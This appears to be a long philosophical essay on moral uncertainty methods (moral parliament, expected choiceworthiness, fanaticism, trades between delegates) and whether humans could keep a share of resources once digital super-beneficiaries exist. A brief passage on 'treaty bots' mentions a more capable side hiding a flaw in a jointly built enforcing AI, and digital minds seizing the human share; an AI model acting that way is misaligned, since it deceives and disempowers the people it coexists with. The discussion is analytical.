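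Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey to model the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The delegates, about two-thirds of whom were utilitarians of various kinds, chose among nine projects. Following the most popular worldview strongly favoured projects to prevent global catastrophes. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness put the money into shrimp welfare and AI, while ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting spread the money across several causes, and Nash bargaining and the moral marketplace spread it most widely.

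In another test, Rethink Priorities multiplied by ten the scale of one project, a fund that raises public awareness of existential threats. The project then did well under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining but not under approval voting. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by the same number doesn't change the result of Nash bargaining, but here only one project's scores rose, so it became more attractive than its competitors. More efficient super-beneficiaries would instead raise total utilitarianism's scores for B and C together and leave its score for A close to zero.

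Rethink Priorities found it hard to agree on many of the settings and warns that some theories, especially those about duties and permissions, may not suit this kind of scoring. These are good reasons not to treat the resulting portfolios as advice. The problems matter less when comparing methods, since every method used the same delegates and projects.

Policies A, B and C have a similar problem. With credences of 60% in total utilitarianism and 40% in the human-centred theory, the main rules give the following results.

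| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Follow the most probable theory | B |
| Ranked-choice voting | B |
| Approval voting, if delegates approve anything worth at least 0.5 | C |
| Expected choiceworthiness with equal ranges | C |
| Expected choiceworthiness with over 6,000 times as much at stake on total utilitarianism | B |
| Newberry and Ord's parliament | C |
| Nash bargaining from each theory's worst outcome | C |
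| Moral marketplace, if resources are divisible | 60% to super-beneficiaries, 40% to humans |

Ranked-choice voting selects B because B has a majority of first choices. Nobody ranks C first, although all 100 delegates would be happy with it. A parliament is therefore likely to protect humans only if its rules reward options that both sides can accept.

### How much the compromise gives away

Policy C prevents replacement and could leave humans very rich, but super-beneficiaries still get 99.99% of everything.

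This can happen even when most delegates are human-centred. With 80 of the 100 seats, they expect 0.8 from the lottery and 0.9 from C, so they prefer C. Someone who is 80% confident that only human well-being matters could therefore end up giving nearly everything to digital minds. The human-centred delegates could use their majority to ask for more, but under the same assumptions, Nash bargaining over every possible division would still give humans about 0.66%.

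The human-centred delegates accept so little only because C scores 0.9 on their theory. If the theory also held that humans should have a say in how the rest of the universe develops, or that it matters that they remain its main inhabitants, C would score well below 0.9. With 80 seats, the human-centred delegates would reject C if it scored below 0.8.

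## Do very large numbers defeat the protection?

The moral parliament can protect humans however efficient super-beneficiaries become, but expected choiceworthiness favors policy B if the stakes are high enough, even with only 1% credence in total utilitarianism. Many philosophers call this fanaticism, and think a procedure has gone wrong if it lets an unlikely possibility decide everything because the numbers attached to it are huge.

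### Small probabilities, small credences and infinite values

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism for someone who is unsure of the facts. It is the view that, for any amount of value and any probability above zero, however small, there is some larger finite amount that is better to have with that probability than the original amount is to have for certain.

Wilkinson's main example involves digital minds. A donor can give $2,000 to a malaria charity, which will certainly save one life, or she can fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The second donation has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful minds to run on positronium. Expected value theory favours the research even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and a large enough finite number of minds gives the same result.

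The donor is unsure what will happen, while someone considering replacement may be unsure which moral theory is true. A low credence in a theory enters the calculation in the same way as a low probability, and the two multiply. If she has a credence of 1% in total utilitarianism, 10% in software being capable of well-being, and 1% in super-beneficiaries being as efficient as forecast, the case for replacement depends on a chance of 1 in 100,000.

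Infinite values cause a different problem. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism but has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. If lying is infinitely wrong on that theory, the lie's expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity, and would be even if his credence were far lower. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely wrong and some chance of being infinitely right, so its expected choiceworthiness is undefined. As Makins observes, the rule then stops working at all, rather than just recommending things that are hard to accept, as it does when the stakes are huge but finite.

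Doug can't avoid the problem by giving these theories zero credence, because then no evidence could ever change his mind. MacAskill and colleagues reply that infinite values cause the same trouble when only the facts are uncertain, so the problem is not a special objection to handling moral uncertainty this way. This is fair, but it means that infinite stakes can't settle whether humans should be replaced. An absolute ban on taking what people need to live seems to rule out B at any credence above zero, and a theory on which creating blissful minds is infinitely important seems to rule out A just as firmly.

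### Insurance or mugging?

Nick Bostrom's case of Pascal's mugging shows why finite stakes are troubling too. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises in return to use secret powers to give you any finite amount of utility you name. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if you think there is any chance he is telling the truth, you can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has positive expected utility.

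Greaves and Ord think that paying the mugger seems wrong, but they don't conclude that people should stop using expected utility theory. The theory explains very well why homeowners buy insurance even though their chance of ever claiming is well under 1%. Greaves and Ord suggest looking for a change to the theory that affects only extremely low probabilities of extremely high stakes. When an unlikely moral theory determines a choice, we then have to ask whether the case is more like insurance or more like the mugging.

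Greaves and Ord consider how low the credence is and how repugnant the recommendation is. A credence in the view that it is good to set cats on fire for fun should be well under 0.0001%, and no procedure should let that view decide anything. The total view deserves far more credence, and when it favours preventing extinction or settling space, it overrides only mild preferences on the other side, so they compare those cases to insurance. They are less comfortable that expected value also implies that a large enough population of lives barely above a critical level is better than any population of excellent lives. This follows from any credence above zero in such views, and most people find it repugnant, so it may be closer to the mugging.

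Greaves and Ord add that even this implication is easier to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion. Most rival views imply only a modest difference in value between the two populations, so it makes some sense to defer to the view that implies an enormous one. That reasoning does not extend to replacement, because B is the worst of the three policies on a human-centred theory.

Replacement therefore doesn't fully fit either comparison. A credence of 1% is higher than many homeowners' chance of making a claim, but the recommendation is repugnant to most people. The move from A to B can be split into two steps. Moving from A to C gives up a tenth of the value on the human-centred theory and secures 99.99% of the value on total utilitarianism, which is much like paying a premium. Moving from C to B gives up the other nine-tenths for the last 0.01%. That looks more like handing over the wallet,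 especially if a trillion times as much is at stake on total utilitarianism, because B then beats C even at a credence of one in 100 million, far below the level at which Greaves and Ord dismiss the view about cats.

However, part of the case for replacement does not depend on extreme numbers. The earlier comparison over a single human's resources favoured super-beneficiaries at a credence of 1%, so changing only how the theory treats tiny probabilities would not change that result.

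### Fanaticism on the other side

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines fanaticism for bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the negative version, for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. This matters because a digital future is a disaster according to some unlikely theories. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that the total view can be outweighed by theories on which more is at stake.

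Suppose someone has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a suffering-focused theory. On total utilitarianism, a unit of happiness has a value of 1 and a unit of suffering has a value of −1. On the suffering-focused theory, happiness has no value and a unit of suffering has a value of −1,000. A digital civilization then has positive expected value only if it contains more than 1,001 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If the ratio is lower than that, a larger civilization with the same ratio has an even lower expected value.

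A high critical level can have a similar effect. Suppose she has 1% credence in the total view and 0.1% in a view that subtracts 2,000 units from the value of every life. Together they are equivalent to a single view that subtracts about 182 units per life. If a super-beneficiary has 100 units of well-being and a human has 1, ten super-beneficiaries count as a loss of about 818 and one human as a loss of about 181. The human is the better option because of a view she thinks is ten times less likely than the total view.

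Both theories would rank an empty universe above A, B and C, so they protect humans only if an empty universe is not an option.

An absolute ban on killing or on taking people's resources is a more natural way to protect humans. MacAskill and colleagues suggest two ways to stop such bans from overriding every other theory. One is to suppose that an absolutist theory only ranks options and has no measure of how much worse a forbidden act is. The other is to change the value on which the theories are assumed to agree. In their example, Doug might suppose that utilitarianism and an absolute ban on lying agree about how bad a lie is, instead of about the value of saving a life. Saving lives then matters infinitely more on utilitarianism than on the ban, and Doug should lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least one 99th of his credence in the ban. The same change would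 allow the happiness of super-beneficiaries to outweigh a ban on taking human resources.

Very large numbers therefore don't always favour digital minds. Under expected choiceworthiness, the answer could depend on small differences between credences in extreme theories, and nobody can reliably estimate those differences.

### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism even though it is counterintuitive. People's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. Jurors in one study were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false positive as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another study, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

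Wilkinson's most original argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley civilization. Suppose a donor rejects fanaticism, so she thinks that some tiny chance of a prize is no better than a modest certain benefit, however large the prize. She doesn't know how much value the Indus Valley contained and can't change it, but the total view counts it in every outcome. Wilkinson shows that if she gives enough probability to extreme amounts, adding this unknown value to both options can make the risky one at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. A very weak principle called stochastic dominance then requires her to prefer the risky option. Yet she knows that if she studied the Indus Valley and learned the true amount, whatever it was, she would stop preferring the risky option.

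She could avoid this by letting her choice depend on how much value there actually was in the distant past, but that seems even stranger. Wilkinson concludes that rejecting fanaticism creates worse problems than accepting it.

One of Wilkinson's replies to critics is less convincing when applied to replacement. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that maximizing expected value makes sense for many repeated gambles, but that each of us lives only once and may never see a long shot succeed. Wilkinson answers that countless people make moral decisions, so taking long shots will benefit the world as a whole. But humanity can be replaced only once, so no later gambles could make up for a bad result.

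Accepting fanaticism also creates problems that aren't specific to humans. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call nearly the same idea "recklessness". They show that, given weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. They imagine our descendants, almost sure that infinite value is impossible, dividing their resources between building a utopia and searching for a way to achieve infinite value. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably devote nearly everything to the search and never stop. A reckless total utilitarian might therefore not choose policy B either, since the resources that would have made super-beneficiaries happy would go to research instead.

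Recklessness also conflicts with basic principles of choice. Suppose a gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected utility is infinite, so it is better than every prize it could pay. Someone who played it would want to exchange whatever she won for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory allows gambles like this unless it violates an even more compelling principle.

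### Capping value or ignoring small chances

The main way to avoid fanaticism is to adopt a bounded view, on which value has an upper limit. If total utilitarianism had a limit of 100,000 times what is at stake on the human-centred theory, someone with 1% credence in it would choose C, however many super-beneficiaries there could be.

A limit on total value makes choices here depend on what exists elsewhere. If distant galaxies are already full of happy beings, total value is close to the limit and super-beneficiaries would add almost nothing, so even a total utilitarian would have little reason to take resources from humans. If those galaxies are empty, a total utilitarian could have a very strong reason to take them. Whether humans kept their resources might therefore depend on events they could neither observe nor affect.

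Beckstead and Thomas also show that limits on value lead to extreme caution. Suppose a coin toss gives you a very long happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Raising the prize from 10¹⁰ happy years to 10⁸⁰ would not be worth one more second of misery on tails, because 10¹⁰ years is already so close to the limit. Stopping suffering from dominating in the same way would require a lower limit on value, which is even harder to believe because it implies that once there is enough misery, adding more hardly matters.

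Adopting a theory with a limit may not be enough. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who has some credence in several theories. She and the theories all rank risky options by expected utility, and she never goes against a ranking that all the theories share. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight above zero. If one theory has no upper limit, neither does the sum, unless another theory cancels it out. So without such cancellation, any credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless, however she compares values across theories.

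Another response is to ignore probabilities or credences below some very small threshold. But whether an outcome falls below the threshold depends on how finely outcomes are divided. Ten happy years might have a probability of one half, while every detailed way those years could go has a probability below the threshold. Likewise, a person could divide total utilitarianism into so many versions that she ignored them all. Beckstead and Thomas consider a more careful rule that avoids this problem, but under that rule, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would still be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

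The threshold would also have to be very high to prevent replacement. It would have to be above 1% to protect humans from someone with a credence of 1% in total utilitarianism. Anyone who applied that threshold to other risks would have no reason to insure a house or to worry about a 1 in 200 chance of human extinction.

Makins suggests that a person should assign the numbers by how much she would want each option if a theory were true, rather than by how much value the theory gives it. Someone might find that even if total utilitarianism were true, she would want B only slightly more than C. Humans would then be safe at a credence of 1%, but this would depend largely on her own attachment to humanity, and someone without it could still choose B.

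*Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, a forum post about a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, describes a middle position called permissivism. On this view, a person's preferences can be incomplete, so she need not be fanatical or anti-fanatical. Permissivism doesn't require anyone to choose B, but if it leaves B and C unranked, it gives no reason to choose C either.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

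Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to value risky options has a serious defect. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and almost certainly dies that night.

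Someone who accepts every exchange is reckless, and someone who refuses one is timid, because she turns down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other possibility is that "better than" is not transitive, so that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness is reckless if any theory in the calculation has no upper limit on value. Capping value or ignoring small chances makes the approach timid. Newberry and Ord accept that their parliament can produce intransitive choices, which they call "almost a necessary price" for avoiding fanaticism. They also suggest that timid approaches to moral uncertainty may be worth exploring.

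Their example has three theories, each with a third of the delegates. Their rankings can be applied to policies A, B and C.

| Delegates | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | B | C | A |
| Favour sharing but put humans first | C | A | B |
| Oppose humans living as dependants of superior beings | A | B | C |

The delegates would vote two to one for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. So whichever option the parliament chooses, two-thirds of the delegates would prefer a different one.

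For most decisions this would be a nuisance, but here it could be fatal. Suppose humans start with everything, which is A. The parliament votes to share, so C replaces A. Years later it votes between C and B, and B wins. A would have beaten B, but by then there are no humans left to give the resources back to.

Voting on proposals separately can also lead to an outcome that is worse according to every theory. Suppose the parliament considers three proposals. Passing each one is 1 unit better than rejecting it according to two of the theories and 10 units worse according to the third, which is a different theory each time. Every proposal passes by two to one, and the combined result is 8 units worse according to every theory than if all three had failed. The delegates can't foresee this if they consider one proposal at a time. Newberry and Ord point out that the problem disappears if the parliament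 makes all of a person's decisions together, but nobody could work out what it would decide.

The parliament also doesn't remove fanaticism from the theories. Total utilitarian delegates may still value a tiny chance of an astronomical good above anything else. If they have 60 of the 100 seats and find a long shot that requires all resources, including the humans' share, C will look almost worthless to them by comparison. If the delegates can't find a compromise, the parliament will choose the long shot.

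Even so, this drawback seems acceptable for the choice between A, B and C. There are few policies to compare, so the parliament could consider them together. In the example above, total utilitarian delegates would lose very little by supporting C, and cutting the human share by slightly more than half would be enough for them to prefer a deal with the delegates who favour sharing. The two groups would have two-thirds of the votes. Expected choiceworthiness could instead require B at a credence of 1%, and a limit on value could make humanity's future depend on how many happy beings live in other galaxies.

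This judgement depends on the parliament settling the whole question at once. If it divided resources between humans and digital minds through a long series of separate votes, the majorities in those votes could still lead it to B.

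## Could the delegates trade the protection away?

In a moral parliament, a theory gets no extra delegates for having more at stake. But the stakes can still affect what its delegates will trade. If total utilitarian delegates think one situation matters enormously more than another, they will give up a lot of influence in the second for a little more in the first.

### Tom and Eve

In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, Wei Dai (2014) imagines two people: Tom, a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, and Eve, an egoist who cares mainly about the near future. Both think the universe is equally likely to support only about 10¹²⁰ computing operations or a number too large for anyone to write out.

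Tom has $1 million. He promises all of it to Eve if the universe is the small one, and she promises him $100,000 if it is the large one. Eve expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100,000, or $450,000. Tom expects to lose the same sum, but he cares about how much good the money does, so the deal is worth making for him if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe as in the small one. It might, because vastly more lives could depend on it there.

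Dai then imagines the same deal inside one person's moral parliament. Total utilitarian delegates would give up their votes in a small universe to get more votes in a large one. Our universe is the small one on the cosmology Dai considers most likely. If the delegates had made the deal while the universe's size was an open question, those who care little about astronomical numbers would now control the parliament.

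Dai's delegates never made such a deal, but Dai asks whether a person should act as if the delegates had. Updateless decision theory suggests the person should, because under that theory an agent follows the plan that would have been best before learning which situation she was in.

### Selling the smaller universe

To apply the trade to policies A, B and C, suppose there are 60 total utilitarian delegates and 40 human-centred ones, and that without a trade they would choose C in both universes. The human-centred score is then 0.9 in each. As before, let a human share of *s* score *s*/(*s* + 0.000011), and assume for simplicity that the same formula holds in both universes.

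The total utilitarian delegates could offer humans the whole small universe in return for cutting the human share of the large one from 0.01% to 0.0044%. The human-centred scores would be about 1 in the small universe and 0.8 in the large one, which still average 0.9, so a slightly better offer would win over the human-centred delegates. The total utilitarian delegates would lose the small universe and gain 0.0056% of the large one, which is a net gain for them if the large universe is worth more than about 18,000 times as much. Between that ratio and roughly 300 million, they would do better still by giving up only part of the small universe, but above that they should give up all of it.

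If the universe then turns out to be small, the result is policy A, and humans keep everything, although the person thinks total utilitarianism is more likely true than not. Even if 99 of the 100 delegates were total utilitarians, they could gain by making the same trade.

This strengthens the protection of humans, but few people would accept the reason for it. The person has learned nothing in favour of humans or against total utilitarianism. She ignores an enormous number of possible happy lives because she once thought there might be even more. Dai reports still caring about those lives, even when assuming that the universe is small. If cosmologists had discovered the opposite, the same deal would have cut the human share by more than half.

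A less extreme version of the trade can happen within one universe. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that super-beneficiaries will be 100 times or 10 million times as efficient as humans. The best trade for the total utilitarian delegates that leaves the human-centred ones no worse off would give humans a little under 2% of resources in the first case and about 0.0044% in the second. This seems reasonable, since it reserves more for humans when super-beneficiaries lose less as a result. Dai's version is harder to accept because the difference in stakes is so large that one side gives up a whole universe.

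Higher stakes make delegates more eager to trade, but they can't get more than the other side has. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates this with two people, Ava and Ben, who each expect to have 50 units of resources. There is a 10% chance that a total view proves correct, in which case each unit does 100 times as much good in Ava's view. Ben values units equally either way. He agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the total view proves correct, in exchange for 6 of hers if it doesn't.

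Ava's expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, while Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4. Even if each unit did a trillion times as much good, trading with Ben could only about double Ava's impact. In a large market she could increase it about tenfold, a limit set by the 10% chance rather than the size of the stakes. Likewise, delegates with 60 of the 100 seats can never hold more than 100, however large the universe is.

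### What human-centred delegates might sell

Policy C already gives up the distant galaxies, which human-centred delegates may not mind if everyone on Earth can live well. They might also trade away their votes on later decisions, which is more dangerous because those decisions could include what happens to Earth.

Suppose the human-centred delegates' theory places 95% of its value on people who live in this century and 5% on everyone later. The parliament must decide who gets the resources this century and who gets them afterwards. Choosing C both times gives a human-centred score of 0.9. The total utilitarian delegates offer to leave humans everything this century in exchange for control over the resources afterwards. This deal scores 0.95, so the human-centred delegates prefer it.

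The total utilitarian delegates also prefer this deal if the future is long enough. They lose a century and gain the 0.01% of later resources that C would have reserved for humans. Even if a digital civilization never grew, the gain would exceed the loss once the civilization had lasted about a million years. Both sides therefore prefer this deal to C, and it ends in replacement.

Human-centred delegates could ask for better terms. If humans kept everything this century and 0.01% afterwards, the human-centred score would be 0.995, and the total utilitarian delegates would still get more than 99.9% of what they want. Nash bargaining that starts from each theory's worst outcome would favour this deal over the one that ends in replacement. But delegates for a theory that counted only people alive today would have no reason to insist on any share after this century, and would trade every later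 vote for a small benefit now. Someone who also thinks humanity's survival matters for its own sake should therefore give that view separate delegates.

Forethought discusses a similar danger for real people, who might sell claims to future resources before they understand what those claims are worth. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little money, and a few insiders became extremely rich. One suggested safeguard is a limit on how much anyone can commit in advance, such as 10% of their eventual claim. Another is a clause that cancels a deal if an AI system chosen by both sides later judges that it was ill-conceived from the start.

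A 10% limit would work well in the parliament. The 40 human-centred delegates would keep at least 36 of their later votes, far more than they need to give the majority a reason to accept C. But the limit would also prevent some trades that every delegate wanted.

### One decision or all of them?

The more decisions the delegates consider together, the more room they have to trade and compromise. Newberry and Ord note that a person could convene the parliament for one dinner, for all her dinners or for every choice she will ever make.

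Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use an example to show what we can miss by making decisions separately. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The combinations of choices have the following scores under each theory.

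| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If she applies Nash bargaining to each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each. Her expected score is then 0 on both theories, with a one in four chance of −9 on both. If she considers the choices together, each delegate gives way on the question that matters less to their theory, and both theories get 9. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't depend on how she groups the choices, as long as the two questions are separate under each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt counted this in favour of expected choiceworthiness in their 2019 paper, but in the version published in 2024 they call it an open question which approach is better.

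The human share in policy C depends on this kind of grouping. Suppose the parliament divides all resources into 10,000 equal parcels and votes on each one separately, with no deals between votes. The 60 total-utilitarian delegates win every vote, so humans get nothing. If the parliament considers all the parcels together, the majority has good reason to give up one in return for the other side's support on the rest.

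Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a shortcut for someone who faces a series of choices. In each one, she should give priority to the theory on which that choice matters most compared with the others she will face. This works for Jenny, but it doesn't help much with replacement, because replacement could be the most important decision anyone ever makes according to both total utilitarianism and the human-centred theory.

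Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, relies on trades over time. Suppose someone has 60% credence that eating meat is permissible and 40% that it is gravely wrong. The agent for the first view could insist on meat, but would do better to accept a salad in exchange for something later, such as more time spent on charity work. Insisting would make the other agent less cooperative later. This gives the majority a reason to compromise only if there will be later decisions. Replacement could be the last decision a person makes, so the majority might lose nothing by insisting.

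A single vote on everything is unworkable, so Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening the parliament when the moral stakes are significant and the options are fairly clear. Replacement certainly meets those conditions. But common sense doesn't determine whether the vote should cover this century or all of time, and human-centred delegates could get very different results in the two cases.

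A single vote on everything would also work badly if the person changed her mind. Suppose her credence in total utilitarianism later falls from 60% to 10%. If the old agreement still binds her, she has to follow a plan based largely on a theory she now thinks is probably false. If it doesn't, the delegates can't rely on promises about later decisions. They could agree on a plan for every way her credences might change, but that would be even harder to work out.

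The delegates may not even want her to learn more about morality. Suppose an inquiry would reveal for certain which theory is true, and she would then choose A or B accordingly. The delegates would see the inquiry as a lottery between A and B. At credences of 60% and 40%, both sides prefer C to that lottery, so they would all vote against the inquiry even if it were free. One remedy is to stipulate that each delegate is sure the evidence will support their own theory. They would then all expect a score of 1 and vote for the inquiry.

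### Does the old deal bind?

Some readers of Dai's post thought better terms would solve the problem. One objected that delegates shouldn't give up power unconditionally, because a good agreement would allocate resources according to what the person discovers. But the trade between Tom and Eve already depends on a discovery. Total utilitarian delegates are willing to have less power if the universe is small, and the other delegates are glad to have more, so neither side would insist on staying flexible in that case.

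Another reader doubted that a real person could carry out the other half of the deal. If she learned that the universe was vast, she might be unable to make the sacrifices that total utilitarianism would require of her. The reader also pointed out that a person doesn't need an imaginary deal to respond sensibly to such news. A donor who divides her money between present needs and the distant future could give more to the future if she learned that it might be much larger than she had thought. This explains why the size of the universe should affect her choices, but it gives her no reason to ignore the future if the universe is small.

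In *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, a 2019 forum discussion started by richard_ngo, John Maxwell suggested making all delegates discount the future at the same rate. Maxwell suspected the problem might return in another form, and it does. Human-centred delegates could care about the distant future as much as total utilitarians do and still gain much less from a larger universe, because humans need only a small share of it to live very well.

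A more promising proposal is that a person should keep only the bargains her delegates would have made if they had known what she knows now. If they had known that the universe was small, the total utilitarian delegates would not have traded away their votes on what to do in it, so she would return to policy C. Jenny's compromise would survive because it doesn't depend on the delegates' ignorance. But the delegates could no longer insure one another against facts they don't yet know, even when they would all benefit.

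Other readers concluded that the parliament is a poor model of how people think or should think. Dai said he had become more sceptical of it but didn't think the difficulty was confined to parliaments. A person who rules out trades may choose an option even though another is at least as good on every theory she takes seriously, but if she allows them, she may have to accept the deal between Tom and Eve. In richard_ngo's thread, Dai called this a central open problem for moral uncertainty in general and said that a version of it also affects expected choiceworthiness. He found it strange that philosophers had written so little about it.

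One such version comes from range normalization, which makes a theory's weight depend on the size of the universe. If the ranges cover every universe she once thought possible, total utilitarianism could have so little influence in ours that she would again choose policy A.

Total utilitarians might also refuse to sell. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai suggests that they could instead try to influence larger universes from this one. For example, if our universe is a simulation running in a much richer one, its inhabitants might find a way out or persuade whoever runs it to release them. Resources here would then be valuable for finding out whether and how they could do this. Total utilitarian delegates would therefore have a strong reason to keep their votes in our universe, and humans could expect no more than the share they would have got without the trade.

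## Would a share reserved for humans last once digital minds exist?

Delegates in a moral parliament keep their promises because we stipulate that they do. But if their bargaining leads someone to support policy C, real humans and real digital minds would have to stick to it, perhaps for millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom see a practical problem, that digital minds would outnumber and outpace the humans the policy protects, and a moral one, that measures that look attractive beforehand may be wrong once there are digital minds who could object to them.

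### How the balance of theories shifts

Suppose someone has 30% credence in total utilitarianism, 30% in a human-centred theory and 40% in a person-affecting theory that adds up gains and losses among beings who already exist. Before digital minds exist, the person-affecting theory counts only humans, so it and the human-centred theory, which together have 70% of her credence, rank policy B last. Once digital minds exist, the person-affecting theory counts them too. It and total utilitarianism, which also have 70% of her credence together, then rank B first, even though her ethical views haven't changed. This shift doesn't require new digital minds to keep appearing, because even a fixed population could use humans' resources to run faster.

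The parliament chooses C before and after the shift, because all the delegates prefer it to a lottery between A and B in both cases. But someone who follows her most probable theory switches from A to B. Under expected choiceworthiness, if the two theories that favour B have equal stakes, B overtakes C when those stakes are about 3,900 times the human stake, compared with about 21,000 times before the shift.

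### Incomes, votes and copies

Familiar egalitarian principles would also threaten the reserved share, because an equal basic income could shrink very quickly as digital minds multiplied. Suppose a fund could give each of eight billion people ten times what they need to survive. Once there were more than 72 billion digital minds, an equal payment would no longer keep a human alive. A population of one million digital minds that doubled every month would pass that number within 17 months. Humans might not be able to live on wages instead, because competition among copies could push pay down to the cost of running a digital mind. Arb Research answers that a state may pay more to those who need more, but this would protect humans only if their payments came first.

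Equal votes threaten the share more directly, because whoever controls the legislature controls transfers and property law. Eight billion humans among 80 trillion digital minds would have 0.01% of the votes. It may also be unclear how to count voters. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that "one person, one vote" assumes separate individuals who persist over time. An artificial person could split into many duplicates before an election and merge again afterwards.

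Shulman and Bostrom propose limits on copying digital minds by analogy with human reproduction. If people could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, societies would surely restrict reproduction. They might require parents to post a bond that covered each child's needs, or issue a fixed number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their vote with their duplicates, so a person who made 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy. Shulman and Bostrom think that if such rules would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

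Vote-sharing removes the political incentive to copy oneself, but it would not stop a company from designing a million slightly different minds that all support it. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote.

On the total view, limiting the number of digital minds enough to keep humans in the majority would lose much of the possible value if most of it came from having many minds. The loss would be smaller if a few very fast or very large minds could use the resources just as well. Humans might then have most of the votes but only 0.01% of the wealth, and their votes would probably carry little power.

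### Keeping a promise at digital speed

Bostrom and Shulman also worry that if wars, revolutions and expropriations were as frequent in digital minds' subjective time as they have been in human history, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. Suppose digital minds think a thousand times faster than people and there is one upheaval per century of their experience. Humans would then face one about every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year life. If they had a 99% chance of keeping their share each time, their chance of keeping it for life would be about 1 in 3,100. If they had a 99.99% chance each time, their lifetime chance would be about 92%.

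Shulman and Bostrom mainly suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds who live very well and want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design the next generation. Bostrom and Shulman add "treaty bots", AIs that enforce a permanent agreement and whose commitment to it can be copied exactly. Two sides that distrust each other could build one together, or the less capable side could design it and the more capable side inspect it. Both methods are risky for humans if they are the less capable side. In a joint project, humans might miss a hidden flaw the other side had inserted, and if they designed the bot alone, they might not be able to make a good enough enforcer. They would have a better chance before digital minds overtook them.

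The share's small size helps protect it. On the total view, seizing it would raise the value of the future from 99.99% to 100% of the maximum, so an attempt would not be worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying all that value. If humans held 10%, an attempt would be worthwhile at any risk below 10%. But this protection weakens as the digital minds' advantage grows, because a strong enough majority could take the human share at almost no risk.

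### Equal status and unequal shares

A stable arrangement could still be unjust, so Shulman and Bostrom test theirs against two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, they have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence.

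Neither principle rules out policy C. Both concern moral status, and Bostrom and Shulman list reasons for treating beings of equal status differently, including different needs, family ties and promises. Most super-beneficiaries would also differ from humans in functionality and experience, so the principles would not apply to them directly. Arb Research adds that the substrate principle is badly named. Someone who believes that only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests.

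A share reserved for biological humans is hardest to justify when it excludes a faithful emulation of a human brain, which would have the same moral status as a biological human. Greater need can't justify the exclusion, because C would give humans far more than they need. Prior ownership and a promise to the people alive when the arrangement began are better justifications. Those people could then keep their portions if they moved their minds onto computers, and could leave their portions to biological or digital heirs. An emulation created later would have no claim of its own, just as a stranger has no claim on someone else's inheritance.

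Shulman and Bostrom also compare humans to minorities that societies protect at considerable expense: the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The first two comparisons are weak. Societies support elderly and disabled people largely because they need help, and because most voters expect to grow old or know they could become disabled, but digital minds would not expect to become human. Rich humans living on a protected fund would be more like the royal family, whose position depends on everyone else's continued tolerance.

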